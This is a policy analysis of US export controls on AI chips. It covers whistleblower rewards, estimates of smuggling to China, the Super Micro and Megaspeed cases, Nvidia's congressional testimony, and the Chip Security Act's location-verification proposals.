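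Kean's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would require the Commerce Department to pay an informant between 10% and 30% of the amount it collects if a tip leads to a fine of more than $1 million. Several informants would share that sum. The department would set the percentage according to how accurate, relevant, timely and useful the information was. The original bill, the U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, had no $1 million threshold but left the department free to pay nothing. A guaranteed minimum is probably worth more to an employee than a lower threshold, as FinCEN's slow start suggests.

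An informant would receive between $25.2 million and $75.6 million on a fine like the $252 million that Applied Materials agreed to pay. An employee deciding whether to come forward can expect far less, because most tips don't lead to a fine. If a tip has a one-in-twenty chance of producing a $50 million fine, the expected reward is between $250,000 and $750,000. For an employee who expects to lose $500,000 in future earnings by reporting, the decision could depend on where in the range the award is likely to fall.

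The bill also tries to reduce that loss. It would bar employers from dismissing or demoting people for reporting a violation, either to the government or inside the company, and from obstructing their contact with the department. An employee who won a retaliation case would get the job back and double the lost pay. Informants could stay anonymous at first by reporting through a lawyer, though the department could require a name before paying.

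#### False and useless tips

Rewards may attract people with grudges, rivals of the accused firm and people who are guessing. Under the bill an informant earns nothing unless the department imposes a fine, which makes wholly invented reports unprofitable. A person who knowingly gives false information would lose protection against retaliation, and the department could bar anyone who repeatedly sends reports that aren't credible.

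Still, a tip takes little effort to send, and each one takes an official's time to review. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in fiscal year 2024, more than 14,000 of them from two people. Duplicates from two known senders are easy to set aside. Thousands of plausible but mistaken tips would be much worse, for the same reason that defensive bank reports are. Under the bill, BIS would have 60 days to decide whether each report was credible and, if it was, to open an investigation. The bill would also create a fund from fines to pay for awards and tip review, and any money left after the awards could go to other enforcement. The fund should help, but fines are collected long after the tips arrive.

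#### Employees who bypass the company

The SEC's 2017 report to Congress found that about 83% of the insiders who had received its whistleblower awards had first raised the matter within the company. That is reassuring for companies that worry an employee who could earn millions from the government will not first tell the compliance department, which might have fixed the problem quickly. Companies have some reason to want internal reports, since Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, found that companies with more of them went on to face fewer lawsuits and smaller settlements.

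The bill puts more limits on awards for the people whose job is to find violations. Directors and officers who learn of a violation through the company's internal processes, and employees of the firms that run its compliance or audits, generally can't collect one. Without this limit, a compliance officer might let a violation grow and then report it for an award. They become eligible if the company is obstructing an investigation, or 120 days after they report internally, during which a diverter could receive several more shipments. They are also eligible when reporting is necessary to prevent "significant financial harm". That phrase fits securities fraud much better than a shipment of chips to a military laboratory, where the harm is not mainly financial.

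Employees who can report to BIS also put pressure on their employer to disclose. A company that waits may lose the reduced penalty for voluntary self-disclosure because an employee reported first. This creates a weaker version of the race that leads cartel members to confess.

Rewards work best when somebody already knows about a diversion, and they do less about a firm that prefers not to look. In the earlier example, a firm lost $110 million if it found a diversion and reported it, but only $45 million on average if it never looked. If rewards raised the detection probability from 30% to 50%, hiding a known diversion would cost $250 million, giving the firm an even stronger reason to report it. But never looking would cost $75 million on average, which is still less than the $110 million lost by finding and reporting the diversion.

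#### Fines that nobody can collect

The people who know about a chip diversion often work abroad, for a reseller, a freight company or a data centre. The bill lets foreigners claim awards unless they are on certain American sanctions or export blacklists. Its list of exclusions doesn't mention people who took part in the violation, so a reseller's employee who helped to relabel servers could apparently claim an award.

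But the award is a share of the fine BIS collects, not the fine it imposes. If BIS fined a shell company in Singapore $100 million and recovered $500,000 before the company dissolved, the informant would receive between $50,000 and $150,000. If a large American manufacturer paid the same fine in full, the informant would receive at least $10 million. An informant therefore gains most by exposing a rich seller that knew about the diversion, and may gain very little by exposing a reseller that deceived its supplier.

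## AI chip sellers: what they must report and what they have said

Under American export law, a manufacturer's liability for a diversion depends largely on what it knew. A chip designer can often say honestly that it did not know where its chips ended up, because several other companies handle them afterward.

### From the designer to the user

Nvidia designs its chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. Server makers such as Super Micro, Dell and Asus build them into servers, which they sell directly or through distributors. The buyer is often a cloud company that installs the servers in a data centre and rents out computing time, possibly to users in another country. Some supply chains are shorter. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, seems to have bought directly from Nvidia as well as from a server maker called Aivres, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch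 AI, a research institute that tracks computing power.

| Company | What it can usually see | What it can easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Sales to each server maker, very large orders, requests for technical support | Smaller buyers that server makers and distributors supply |
| Server maker | The buyer's name, the delivery address, the serial numbers | Whether the servers stay at that address |
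| Distributor | Who paid, and often the shipping route | Who owns the buyer, and whom it resells to |
| Cloud company | Where the chips are and who rents them | Who is behind a customer that is a shell company |

Nvidia can check on buyers further down the supply chain when it chooses to. A Chinese broker's $120 million order was large enough to trigger a mandatory visit by Nvidia staff to check that the buyer had installed the equipment properly. Epoch AI nevertheless counts the order's 2,400 chips as smuggled. Inspections can also fail because smugglers prepare for them. In written testimony to the House science committee, the policy analyst Gregory Allen cited a December 2024 investigation by the technology news site The Information, which found that smugglers who expected an inspection copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and attached them to other machines.

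### What the law requires of a seller

No general rule requires a chip seller to tell BIS that a customer has diverted chips, and Morrison Foerster lists no such duty among the changes in the rule of 19 November 2026. As before, the seller only has to stop dealing in the chips once it knows of the violation.

The export rules define "knowledge" to include not only certainty but also "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen. An authority can infer that awareness if a firm consciously disregarded facts or deliberately avoided learning them, which is why the warning signs in BIS's guidance matter. A seller that ships 5,000 servers to a buyer with room for 500, for example, will struggle to claim later that it knew nothing. BIS can also settle the question in advance by sending an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence to supply a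 particular customer.

Before 19 November 2026, a seller could generally ship advanced chips to a Singaporean company in Singapore without a licence, so its liability depended almost entirely on this knowledge standard. Sales to Singapore and four other countries now need licences, and a seller must tell BIS in its application who will use the chips and for what. It must also correct those statements if the facts change. This duty is the closest a chip seller comes to having to report a customer, and it now covers many more sales.

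Sellers must file reports on licence-free sales to American-headquartered buyers in these countries. These reports could work like the DEA's sales database, since the seller doesn't decide which sales are suspicious enough to include. They would be most useful if BIS compared them with what is in the buyers' data centres. The licence exemption gives smugglers a reason to set up a parent company in the United States.

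The rule's separate licence requirement for remote use applies worldwide and covers data centres that serve companies headquartered in China, Macau or any other country under an American arms embargo. It also depends on what the seller knows. Computing power counts as "significant" above 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of a chip's speed. An H100, the Nvidia chip that analysts often use as a benchmark, scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 of them. An operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's work among data centres that it runs as one network. The requirement also covers a later change of use, even if the company now holding the chips had no part in the original sale.

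Data centres that were already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". This comes close to compulsory self-reporting, because an operator can't apply without revealing its Chinese customers. An operator that stays silent risks losing its supply of new chips, while one that applies may be allowed to keep the customer. Operators will have much less incentive to apply if they expect BIS to refuse. Morrison Foerster also describe the government's claims about the legality of earlier deployments as contestable, so some operators may think they have no violation to report.

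### How many chips have reached China

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025 (90% confidence interval), with a median of 660,000. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, so a newer chip can count as two or more. The median would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

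Every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then reach someone in China, so Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways, from diversion and from resale. For the diversion estimate, it collected allegations from indictments and press investigations in 2024 and 2025, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, then scaled it up to account for undiscovered cases. The resale estimate multiplies the number of vendors in China's grey market by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024 it assumes between 38 and 150 vendors, most of them selling between 200 and 12,000 chips a year. Epoch AI ran both calculations many times with randomly drawn inputs. The median was 530,000 for the diversion estimate and 700,000 for the resale estimate, and the final figure is a weighted blend of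 the two.

The diversion estimate depends heavily on the share of smuggling that has been discovered. Epoch AI assumed a median of about 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. If the known cases include 130,000 H100-equivalents that actually reached China, the total is 1.3 million at a discovery rate of 10%, but about 160,000 at 80%. Allegations involving Super Micro and Megaspeed account for nearly nine tenths of the H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's table of diversion cases, and the model allows for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China.

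The resale figures have different weaknesses. Epoch AI took much of its method from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, which estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. As part of that work, CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claimed stock implied around 100,000 H100s, but the researchers called the data patchy and probably unreliable. Several sellers may also have been advertising the same chips.

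Customs records are a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Two countries' trade figures rarely match exactly, but a sixfold difference is hard to explain by routine errors. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, used Chinese government records and other data to identify three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach Chinese users, including direct acquisition by universities and research institutes. The combined evidence of large-scale smuggling is strong, although the true total could easily be half or twice the median estimate.

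### The Super Micro indictment

In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged three people linked to Super Micro, including a co-founder, with conspiring to send restricted servers to China. Prosecutors allege that the defendants arranged for the company to sell $2.5 billion of servers to an unnamed firm in Southeast Asia, and that brokers sent most of them on to China. They specifically allege that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025. Epoch AI reads other passages of the indictment as implying that at least half of the $2.5 billion worth did. These allegations are against the individuals and are not findings against Super Micro.

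Prosecutors say Company-1 could not have stored or used all the servers it was buying. If so, anyone at Super Micro who compared the orders with Company-1's data centres could have noticed the problem, while Nvidia would have seen only that Super Micro was selling a lot of servers. But the people best placed to notice were allegedly running the scheme. Senior management must authorise a voluntary self-disclosure, so a company whose co-founder is involved in a diversion is unlikely to submit one.

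BIS put a hold on shipments to Company-1 long before prosecutors made their allegations public. Epoch AI mentions this gap as a reason to think the government has other investigations under way that nobody outside it knows about.

### "No evidence" in May 2025

In May 2025, while Nvidia was lobbying against export restrictions, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion." He pointed out that one of Nvidia's newest systems weighs nearly two tons and would not fit in a backpack. He added that customers want to keep buying from Nvidia, so "they monitor themselves very carefully".

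There was already considerable evidence of smuggling. Allen writes that in mid-2024 journalists interviewed participants in eight smuggling networks, each of which gave evidence of completed deals worth more than $100 million. The New York Times and the Wall Street Journal each found dozens of sellers in China that year. In March 2025 Bloomberg reported that Singapore was investigating possible fraud in shipments of Nvidia chips. The weight of a system is also weak evidence against smuggling, since smugglers can use freight companies, and Nvidia's newest chips also come in ordinary servers that weigh far less.

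Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, made a similar case in a letter to the Commerce Secretary in March 2026, just after the Super Micro indictment (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). They said that reporting available at the time had contradicted Huang. They asked the department to suspend or reconsider Nvidia's licences for China and Southeast Asia, and to determine whether the company's leaders had misled officials.

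Some of the letter's examples are weaker than others. It cites a rise of more than 3,000% in Malaysia's imports of AI chips, but Malaysia was also building many legitimate data centres. It also mentions Chinese engineers who carried hard drives to Malaysia, but they were apparently using chips that stayed there, which the rules then generally allowed. The letter's estimate that $1 billion of chips reached China in three months comes from a Financial Times article of July 2025, so Huang could not have read it in May.

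Huang was talking to reporters, not filing a report with BIS, but Nvidia had the same commercial reasons to play down diversion in either case. His claim that customers monitor themselves also gets the incentives wrong. A customer that wants to keep buying has good reason not to divert chips if it expects to be caught, but once it has diverted some, it has just as much reason to hide it.

### Megaspeed: a dated record

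Megaspeed, founded in 2023, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, according to a Bloomberg investigation that Epoch AI quotes. Nvidia had catalogued servers containing about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has publicly accounted for the other 50,000. They could have been in storage, in transit or at sites that Nvidia did not visit, or Megaspeed could have sent them to China.

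The most reliable dates come from a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026). Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, gave other dates in an interview with lawmakers on 2 December 2026. The Republican majority summarised that interview in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* (2026) gives one more date. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) collects press reports, many of which rely on unnamed officials.

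| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | The Commerce Department notices suspicious activity and opens an inquiry | Joint statement |
| Late 2024 | US authorities seek records related to Megaspeed | Teter's testimony |
| May 2025 | Commerce investigators ask Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed | Joint statement |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list | Joint statement and Nvidia; Teter dates his instruction to October |
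| June 2025 | BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspect Megaspeed and interview its chief executive | Joint statement |
| August 2025 | Teter emails BIS officials about the case, and they decline a meeting | Unnamed official, in press reports |
| September 2025 | Singapore asks the United States for help, and later says it received little | Press reports |
| After June 2025 | The Justice Department takes the lead in a criminal investigation | Joint statement |
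| 23 November 2026 | The Commerce Department blacklists Megaspeed and six affiliates | Official act |

The US has put Megaspeed on a blacklist called the Entity List. American firms need a licence to supply a listed company, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually refuses (Stanciuc, 2026, *US blacklists Megaspeed*). BIS needs only reasonable cause to add a company, so a listing is much weaker evidence than a conviction. No charges against Megaspeed were public at the start of December 2026, and the company denies the allegations. The Justice Department has subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Nvidia's Tim Teter faces Congress as DOJ subpoenas Nvidia as a witness*.

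Nvidia's defence is that it acted before it had to. According to *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026), a spokesperson said the company blocked Megaspeed in June 2025 although BIS had neither blacklisted Megaspeed nor sent an "is informed" letter. But the block came a month after investigators asked for Nvidia's sales records, so the company already knew the government was interested. The joint statement credits the Commerce Department's own monitoring with finding the case and doesn't mention any report from Nvidia.

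Nvidia did contact BIS about Megaspeed, but apparently to get information. According to the committee, Teter learned in 2025 that Nvidia executives had met Megaspeed's chief executive and its lawyer to discuss the Singaporean investigation, and understood that the executives wanted him to find out what was going on. BIS officials told him it would be "highly unusual" to discuss an ongoing investigation. Jensen Huang had a conflict of interest because of his personal relationship with Alice Huang (no relation), who was then Megaspeed's chief executive. When lawmakers asked whether Jensen Huang had wanted Nvidia to approach BIS as a favour to her, Teter said one "must consider the possibility".

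The sales block may also have been incomplete. Teter indicated that Nvidia might not have told the server makers that distribute its products in Southeast Asia about it. If it didn't, they could have kept supplying Megaspeed without breaking any rule they knew of. A report to BIS would not have solved this by itself, since BIS already had suspicions and took until November 2026 to warn other sellers through the blacklist.

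Teter also said that in 2025 he might not have treated up to 50 missing Blackwell chips, Nvidia's newest generation at the time, as a sign of smuggling. At the average price implied by the Super Micro figures, 50 chips are worth about $1.6 million. Opioid distributors had the same kind of discretion when they decided which orders to call suspicious. Some tolerance is reasonable, since a large data centre can innocently lose track of a few chips. But a smuggler who learned the threshold could stay below it at each of many sites.

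### What Huang told Congress

Huang gave a sworn interview to two House committees on 1 December 2026 and testified before the Senate Banking Committee two days later. In between, the written statement changed. Hanson (2026), in *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony*, compared the two versions:

| Subject | 1 December | 3 December |
|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed | "Megaspeed did not divert chips to China, to the best of my knowledge" | "I did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China" |
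| Nvidia's past compliance | He believed that it had complied with all export control laws | No such assurance |
| Smuggling in general | Nothing on the limits of what Nvidia can do | "No company alone can stop smuggling" |

The earlier sentence makes a qualified claim about what Megaspeed did. The later one describes only what Huang believed at the time, so it could be true even if a court found that Megaspeed had diverted every missing chip. It also suits a law that makes liability depend on knowledge. Huang told the senators that he had seen reports raising new questions about Megaspeed and wanted to "get to the bottom of this". Nvidia has also announced new compliance measures.

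Huang also abandoned his May 2025 position during the House interview. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026) reports that after repeated questions he accepted that there was evidence of chip smuggling. The committee's Republican majority, which is openly critical of him, chose these highlights, but its senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, gave the same account. Accepting that some chips reached China is not an admission that Nvidia broke the law.

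The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026) counts 138 uses of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know". It reports that Huang could not say how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks Nvidia had made or why it stopped selling. Although the head of such a large company can't know every customer's account, Megaspeed had been one of Nvidia's bigger customers, Huang had 27 days to prepare, and the company had been answering questions about Megaspeed for weeks. He also said that he routinely deletes his messages, which makes it harder to establish what he knew.

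Brian Mast, who chairs the Foreign Affairs Committee, said Huang had named Teter as the executive with final responsibility for export compliance. Teter told the committee he believed Huang had withheld information from him. If both accounts are right, the executive responsible for deciding what to tell BIS lacked facts that the chief executive had. At the Senate hearing, Warren accused Huang of repeatedly lying to the public and to investors (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*), but nobody has established that he did so knowingly.

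Nvidia's view of diversion also matters for sales to China that the government allows. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed its policy in January 2026, in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), and has been considering licences for the H200, an older chip than the Blackwell models. Teter said that BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, sent him draft security conditions for these sales, and that he collected edits from Chinese buyers including Alibaba and ByteDance. The buyers asked to use two intermediaries that press reports had linked to smuggling. When lawmakers raised those reports, Teter questioned whether preventing diversion within China mattered. It matters a good deal if licences are meant to keep the chips from the Chinese military.

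### Would a report pay?

The earlier calculation can be applied to chips, using the usual maximum civil penalty of twice the transaction's value. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making the product, has been a little above 70% in recent financial years. Suppose a seller has gross margin m and expects future sales to the customer worth k times the past sale. If it is liable for the past sale but would pay no penalty after reporting, it gains by reporting only when the detection probability exceeds mk/(2 + mk).

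With m at 0.7, this is 26% if future sales would equal the past sale, and 51% if they would be three times as large. The table adds a server maker with a roughly typical margin of 10%, and a seller that must still pay half the maximum penalty after reporting.

| Seller and penalty after reporting | Future sales equal to the past sale | Future sales three times the past sale |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer, no penalty | 26% | 51% |
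| Chip designer, half the maximum | 63% | 76% |
| Server maker, no penalty | 5% | 13% |
| Server maker, half the maximum | 52% | 57% |

A server maker loses much less by reporting than a chip designer, because it earns little on each sale and the fine depends on the full price. It also knows more about the buyer. The server maker is therefore probably easier to persuade to report, provided that the people running it are not part of the scheme. Higher fines would help persuade both. If Congress doubled the maximum to four times the transaction's value, the chip designer's thresholds would fall to 15% and 34%, assuming no penalty after reporting.

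These figures may overstate the lost sales. When AI chips are scarce, a seller that drops one customer can sell the same chips to another, so reporting diversion costs it almost no revenue. By that reasoning, Nvidia had little commercial reason to protect Megaspeed.

But a report can affect more than one customer. In the November 2026 rule, BIS imposed licence requirements on five whole countries, citing the risk of diversion. If a seller expects that admitting to one diversion will bring restrictions on a region where it hopes to sell ten times as much, the threshold rises to 78%, even with full amnesty. Concern about wider restrictions fits Huang's denial in May 2025 better than a wish to keep any single customer, since the company was then arguing against tighter controls in general.

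If the seller isn't liable for the past sale, for example because the buyer deceived it despite proper checks, it has no fine to avoid by reporting. Reporting would certainly lose it the future sales, while staying silent would lose them only if the authorities found out, so a seller that cares only about profit never reports. It must stop supplying the customer once it knows about the diversion, but the law gives it almost no reason to tell BIS why it stopped.

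### How likely is detection?

Epoch AI's 25% is close to the lower threshold for a chip designer, but it is an assumption about how much smuggling is discovered, including by journalists. A seller cares about the chance that the government will penalise it. If a quarter of diversions are discovered, and the government pursues half of those and can prove the seller knew in half of the cases it pursues, the detection probability is about 6%. That is only just above the lowest threshold in the table, which is for a server maker that expects full amnesty and modest future sales.

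BIS has few people to raise that figure. In early 2025 it had fewer than 600 staff for all its licensing and enforcement, and about a dozen export control officers posted abroad. One of them, based in Singapore, covered most of Southeast Asia. If each inspection took three working days, including travel and the report, one officer doing nothing else could complete about 80 a year. The joint statement reports 17 people charged in six semiconductor smuggling investigations since January 2025. These cases involve billions of dollars, so a large smuggler does run a real risk, but six investigations are few compared with the number of vendors journalists found in China.

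Staffing doesn't explain all of the delay in blacklisting Megaspeed. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was suspicious in 2024 and inspected the company in June 2025, but took another 17 months to blacklist it. According to unnamed sources in press reports, the Commerce Department paused its work because the Justice Department asked it to. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly blamed Commerce, saying that four departments had wanted the listing for months but "commerce has the pen". Commerce says it followed the rules. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule, which is unusual for a rule that BIS must enforce.

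## Making reports of chip diversion checkable

A chip seller that faces only a 6% chance of detection has little reason to tell BIS about a diversion. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would raise that chance by requiring regular checks on the location of exported AI chips. It would also let BIS demand a report whenever a check fails, so reporting would depend less on the seller's suspicions.

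### What the Chip Security Act would require

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, offered a version of the Act in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The amendment covers advanced chips and servers that are already under export control, if their makers design or market them for data centres. It excludes ordinary processors, chips for network switches, and anything inside the United States. A smuggler who bought servers through an American front company could therefore take them abroad with no check in place, unless the manufacturer had built one into every chip.

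Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered products that go to a foreign country or change hands within one. It could accept any of these:

- periodic on-site audits or inventories;
- periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, from an American-headquartered company that can show it controls them securely, or from another company that the department considers reliable;
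- "ping-based" location verification, in which a chip answers messages from a trusted server;
- another method that shows with "significant confidence" that the chip has not gone to a forbidden destination.

The department could set different requirements for different regions and companies. It would not have to require a kill switch or any physical change to the hardware. Breaking the rules would count as an export violation, so the maximum civil fine would usually be twice the value of the transaction. After giving Congress 30 days' notice, the department could also waive the requirements if they put American chips at too great a disadvantage against foreign ones.

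The original bill, the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), gave the department 180 days instead of a year. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that stronger mechanisms might not become mandatory until about four years after enactment, because the department would have two years to assess them and two more to require them.

The bill has met little open resistance in Congress. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. By July it was in a package of changes to the Senate's defence bill, according to a news report republished by Sen. Jim Banks's office. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that House and Senate leaders later agreed to attach it to the final defence bill, and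 that Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott gave the last necessary approval on 3 December. A few days later, Banks described several senators' export-control measures as "baked into that bill", according to IANS. Congress passes a defence bill every year, so the Act's prospects were good, but it was not yet law in early December and the final wording could differ from Huizenga's bill.

### From "credible information" to a failed check

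Under the 2025 bill, a company with an export licence or other authorisation would have had to report promptly to BIS if it obtained "credible information" that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user, or had been tampered with. The bill did not define "credible", so each company would have decided what counted. A seller whose exports needed no licence could also have argued that the duty did not apply to it. That argument would have covered many sales to Singapore until November 2026.

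This duty would do little to make a reluctant firm look for diversion. In the earlier example, finding and reporting a diversion cost the firm $110 million, while never looking cost it $45 million on average. A heavier penalty for hiding credible information would change neither figure, so the firm would still do best to avoid getting that information.

The House committee's version of March 2026, which Rehman quotes, changed what triggers a report. If a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been illegally diverted to a destination of concern, and a reasonable time to repair the mechanism had passed, the company would have to tell BIS. It would have to do so even if nobody there suspected anything. This would remove the kind of discretion that Nvidia's general counsel described when he said he might not have treated up to 50 missing chips as a sign of smuggling.

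If such a check caught 80% of diversions and BIS saw the results, never looking would cost the firm in the example $120 million on average, more than the $110 million it would lose by finding and reporting the diversion. If only the firm saw the results, the detection probability would remain at 30% and the firm would still choose not to look.

Huizenga's June text weakens this part of the bill. The committee's version said the final rule "includes" a reporting requirement, but the June text says it "may include" one, so the department could require checks without requiring anyone to report the failures. The June text also leaves open who would have to report. If only the data-centre operator had to, the company most likely to be diverting the chips would be reporting on itself. The requirement would cover only diversion to countries under an American arms embargo, such as China, and others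 that the department adds, whereas the 2025 bill would have covered a chip that went to the wrong user in Malaysia.

False alarms are the main drawback of an automatic trigger. Suppose a million chips are used honestly abroad and 1% fail to respond in a given month because of repairs, power cuts or network faults. BIS would receive 10,000 useless reports, far more than its staff could investigate. If companies had 30 days to fix the problem and succeeded 95% of the time, 500 would remain. BIS could shorten the list further by asking for one report per site. Smugglers tend to move whole servers, so a cluster of unresponsive chips is more suspicious than a single one.

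### How a chip can show where it is

Ping-based verification uses the time a message takes to travel. One check works like this:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret digital key, which the chip can use to sign messages but should never reveal.
2. A "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a random number, which nobody could have predicted.
3. The chip signs the number and sends it back.
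4. The server confirms that the signature belongs to that chip and records how long the reply took.
5. The server converts the time into a maximum distance.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. If a chip's reply reaches the server 10 milliseconds after the server sends a message, the signal had at most 5 milliseconds to travel each way, so the chip is within 1,000 km. It is usually much closer, because cables do not run straight and both the network equipment and the chip add delay. Repeating the test from several servers at known locations gives a circle around each one, and the chip must lie where all the circles overlap.

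Suppose the server is in Singapore. The nearest Chinese province, Hainan, is almost 2,000 km away, so a chip that answers in 10 milliseconds is not in China. A smuggler could leave a computer in Singapore to receive the message, but that computer would have to forward it to the chip in China for a signature and wait for the answer. Over fibre this would take almost 20 milliseconds. A direct radio link could be faster, because radio waves travel through air at about 300 km per millisecond, but even a perfect link would need about 13 milliseconds.

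The same reply would not show whether the chip was in Singapore, Malaysia or Jakarta. The method is also harder to use near a border. Hanoi is about 140 km from China, so a server in Hanoi could rule out China only if the chip replied within about 1.4 milliseconds.

A fast reply proves that the chip is near, but a slow one may be caused by a congested network. A smuggler can add delay but can't remove it, so cheating with the timing can only make a chip look farther away than it is. A chip that is switched off or disconnected doesn't reply at all. The method is therefore much better at clearing honest buyers than at proving diversion, and the authorities still need a way to follow up on chips that don't reply.

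Other limits are more serious. If someone extracts the chip's secret key, another computer in Singapore can answer in the chip's place. Someone can also ship a chip abroad within days of a check, so the checks have to be frequent. A reply also doesn't show who is using the chip. If a Chinese company secretly rented computing power in Malaysia, the chips would pass every location check, although the November 2026 rule may require a licence for that use.

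#### Inspections and company statements

An inspector can check whether a data centre has enough power for its servers and whose staff are running them, which a ping can't reveal. But an operator that knows the inspection date can borrow servers from another site, and smugglers have already copied serial numbers onto other machines to deceive inspectors. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, argues that "periodic" inspections should be random or at very short notice, as some nuclear inspections are. The criticism is sound, and the department could address it in the rule without new legislation. Inspectors could also have each server sign a message while they watched, so that they wouldn't have to trust its label.

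Pings and inspections work best together. Suppose there are 1,000 data centres to check and one export control officer can visit 80 a year. If the officer chooses at random, each site has an 8% chance of a visit. If 950 of them pass a ping check, the officer can visit the other 50 and still make 30 random visits to sites that passed.

A company's statement that its chips are accounted for is the cheapest check but also the weakest, because it is a self-report. It makes most sense for a large American cloud company that runs its own data centre abroad, repairs its own machines and would lose far more from a false statement than it could gain from a few thousand diverted chips. The bill mostly limits the option to such companies, but it also lets the department accept statements from other firms it considers reliable. That power could become a large loophole if foreign resellers qualified.

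### What Nvidia has offered

On 30 November 2026, the day before its chief executive's interview with House committees, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. Neoclouds are companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Nvidia says the tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits, and that it already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, adds that the tool is free and open source, and uses cryptography to check that a GPU is genuine and unaltered.

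That coverage is small, since Megaspeed alone had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. The new requirement should increase it considerably, but it applies to neoclouds, not every foreign buyer. It apparently would not cover a university or a reseller posing as an ordinary business, and C4ADS identified universities and research institutes as one route by which restricted chips reach Chinese users.

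Nvidia will also keep sending staff to customers' sites after shipment. It has created several senior posts. A chief compliance officer, whom it was still recruiting at the end of November, will report to both the chief executive and the board. The chief security officer and a new vice president for intelligence and national security will report to the chief executive. The board has set up a committee to oversee national security and export controls.

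| Measure | Who holds the results | Who can check them | When BIS learns of a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet Intelligence | The customer, and probably Nvidia, which offers it as a managed service | BIS, in an audit | When it carries out an audit |
| Visits after shipment | Nvidia | Nvidia's board, or BIS if it demands the records | When it asks, or when Nvidia decides to tell it |
| New compliance and security posts | Nvidia | Nvidia's board | When Nvidia decides to tell it |

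The last column reflects the lack of any general duty to report a customer. For licensed sales, the duty to correct statements in a licence application would cover a clear finding that servers had left Singapore, but an unanswered ping might not be clear enough to trigger it. The licence may also belong to a server maker, which might not know what Nvidia's tool had found.

Nvidia's catalogue of the chips it saw on its visits to Megaspeed could have revealed a large gap between the chips there and those sold. Such data only helps enforcement if someone compares it with the sales records and tells BIS about any difference.

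The reporting lines are also weaker than they look, because Jensen Huang has a conflict of interest over Megaspeed. According to Martin, the board reportedly forced Huang to resign in November and reinstated him 11 days later. A compliance officer who can go straight to the board can bypass a conflicted chief executive, but the intelligence chief, whose team may be the first to hear about a suspicious customer, reports only to Huang.

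### The industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the bill, has since said that Nvidia's technical staff privately told him the requirements were feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) summarises an interview in which he recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". The staff never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to journalists' questions about his account.

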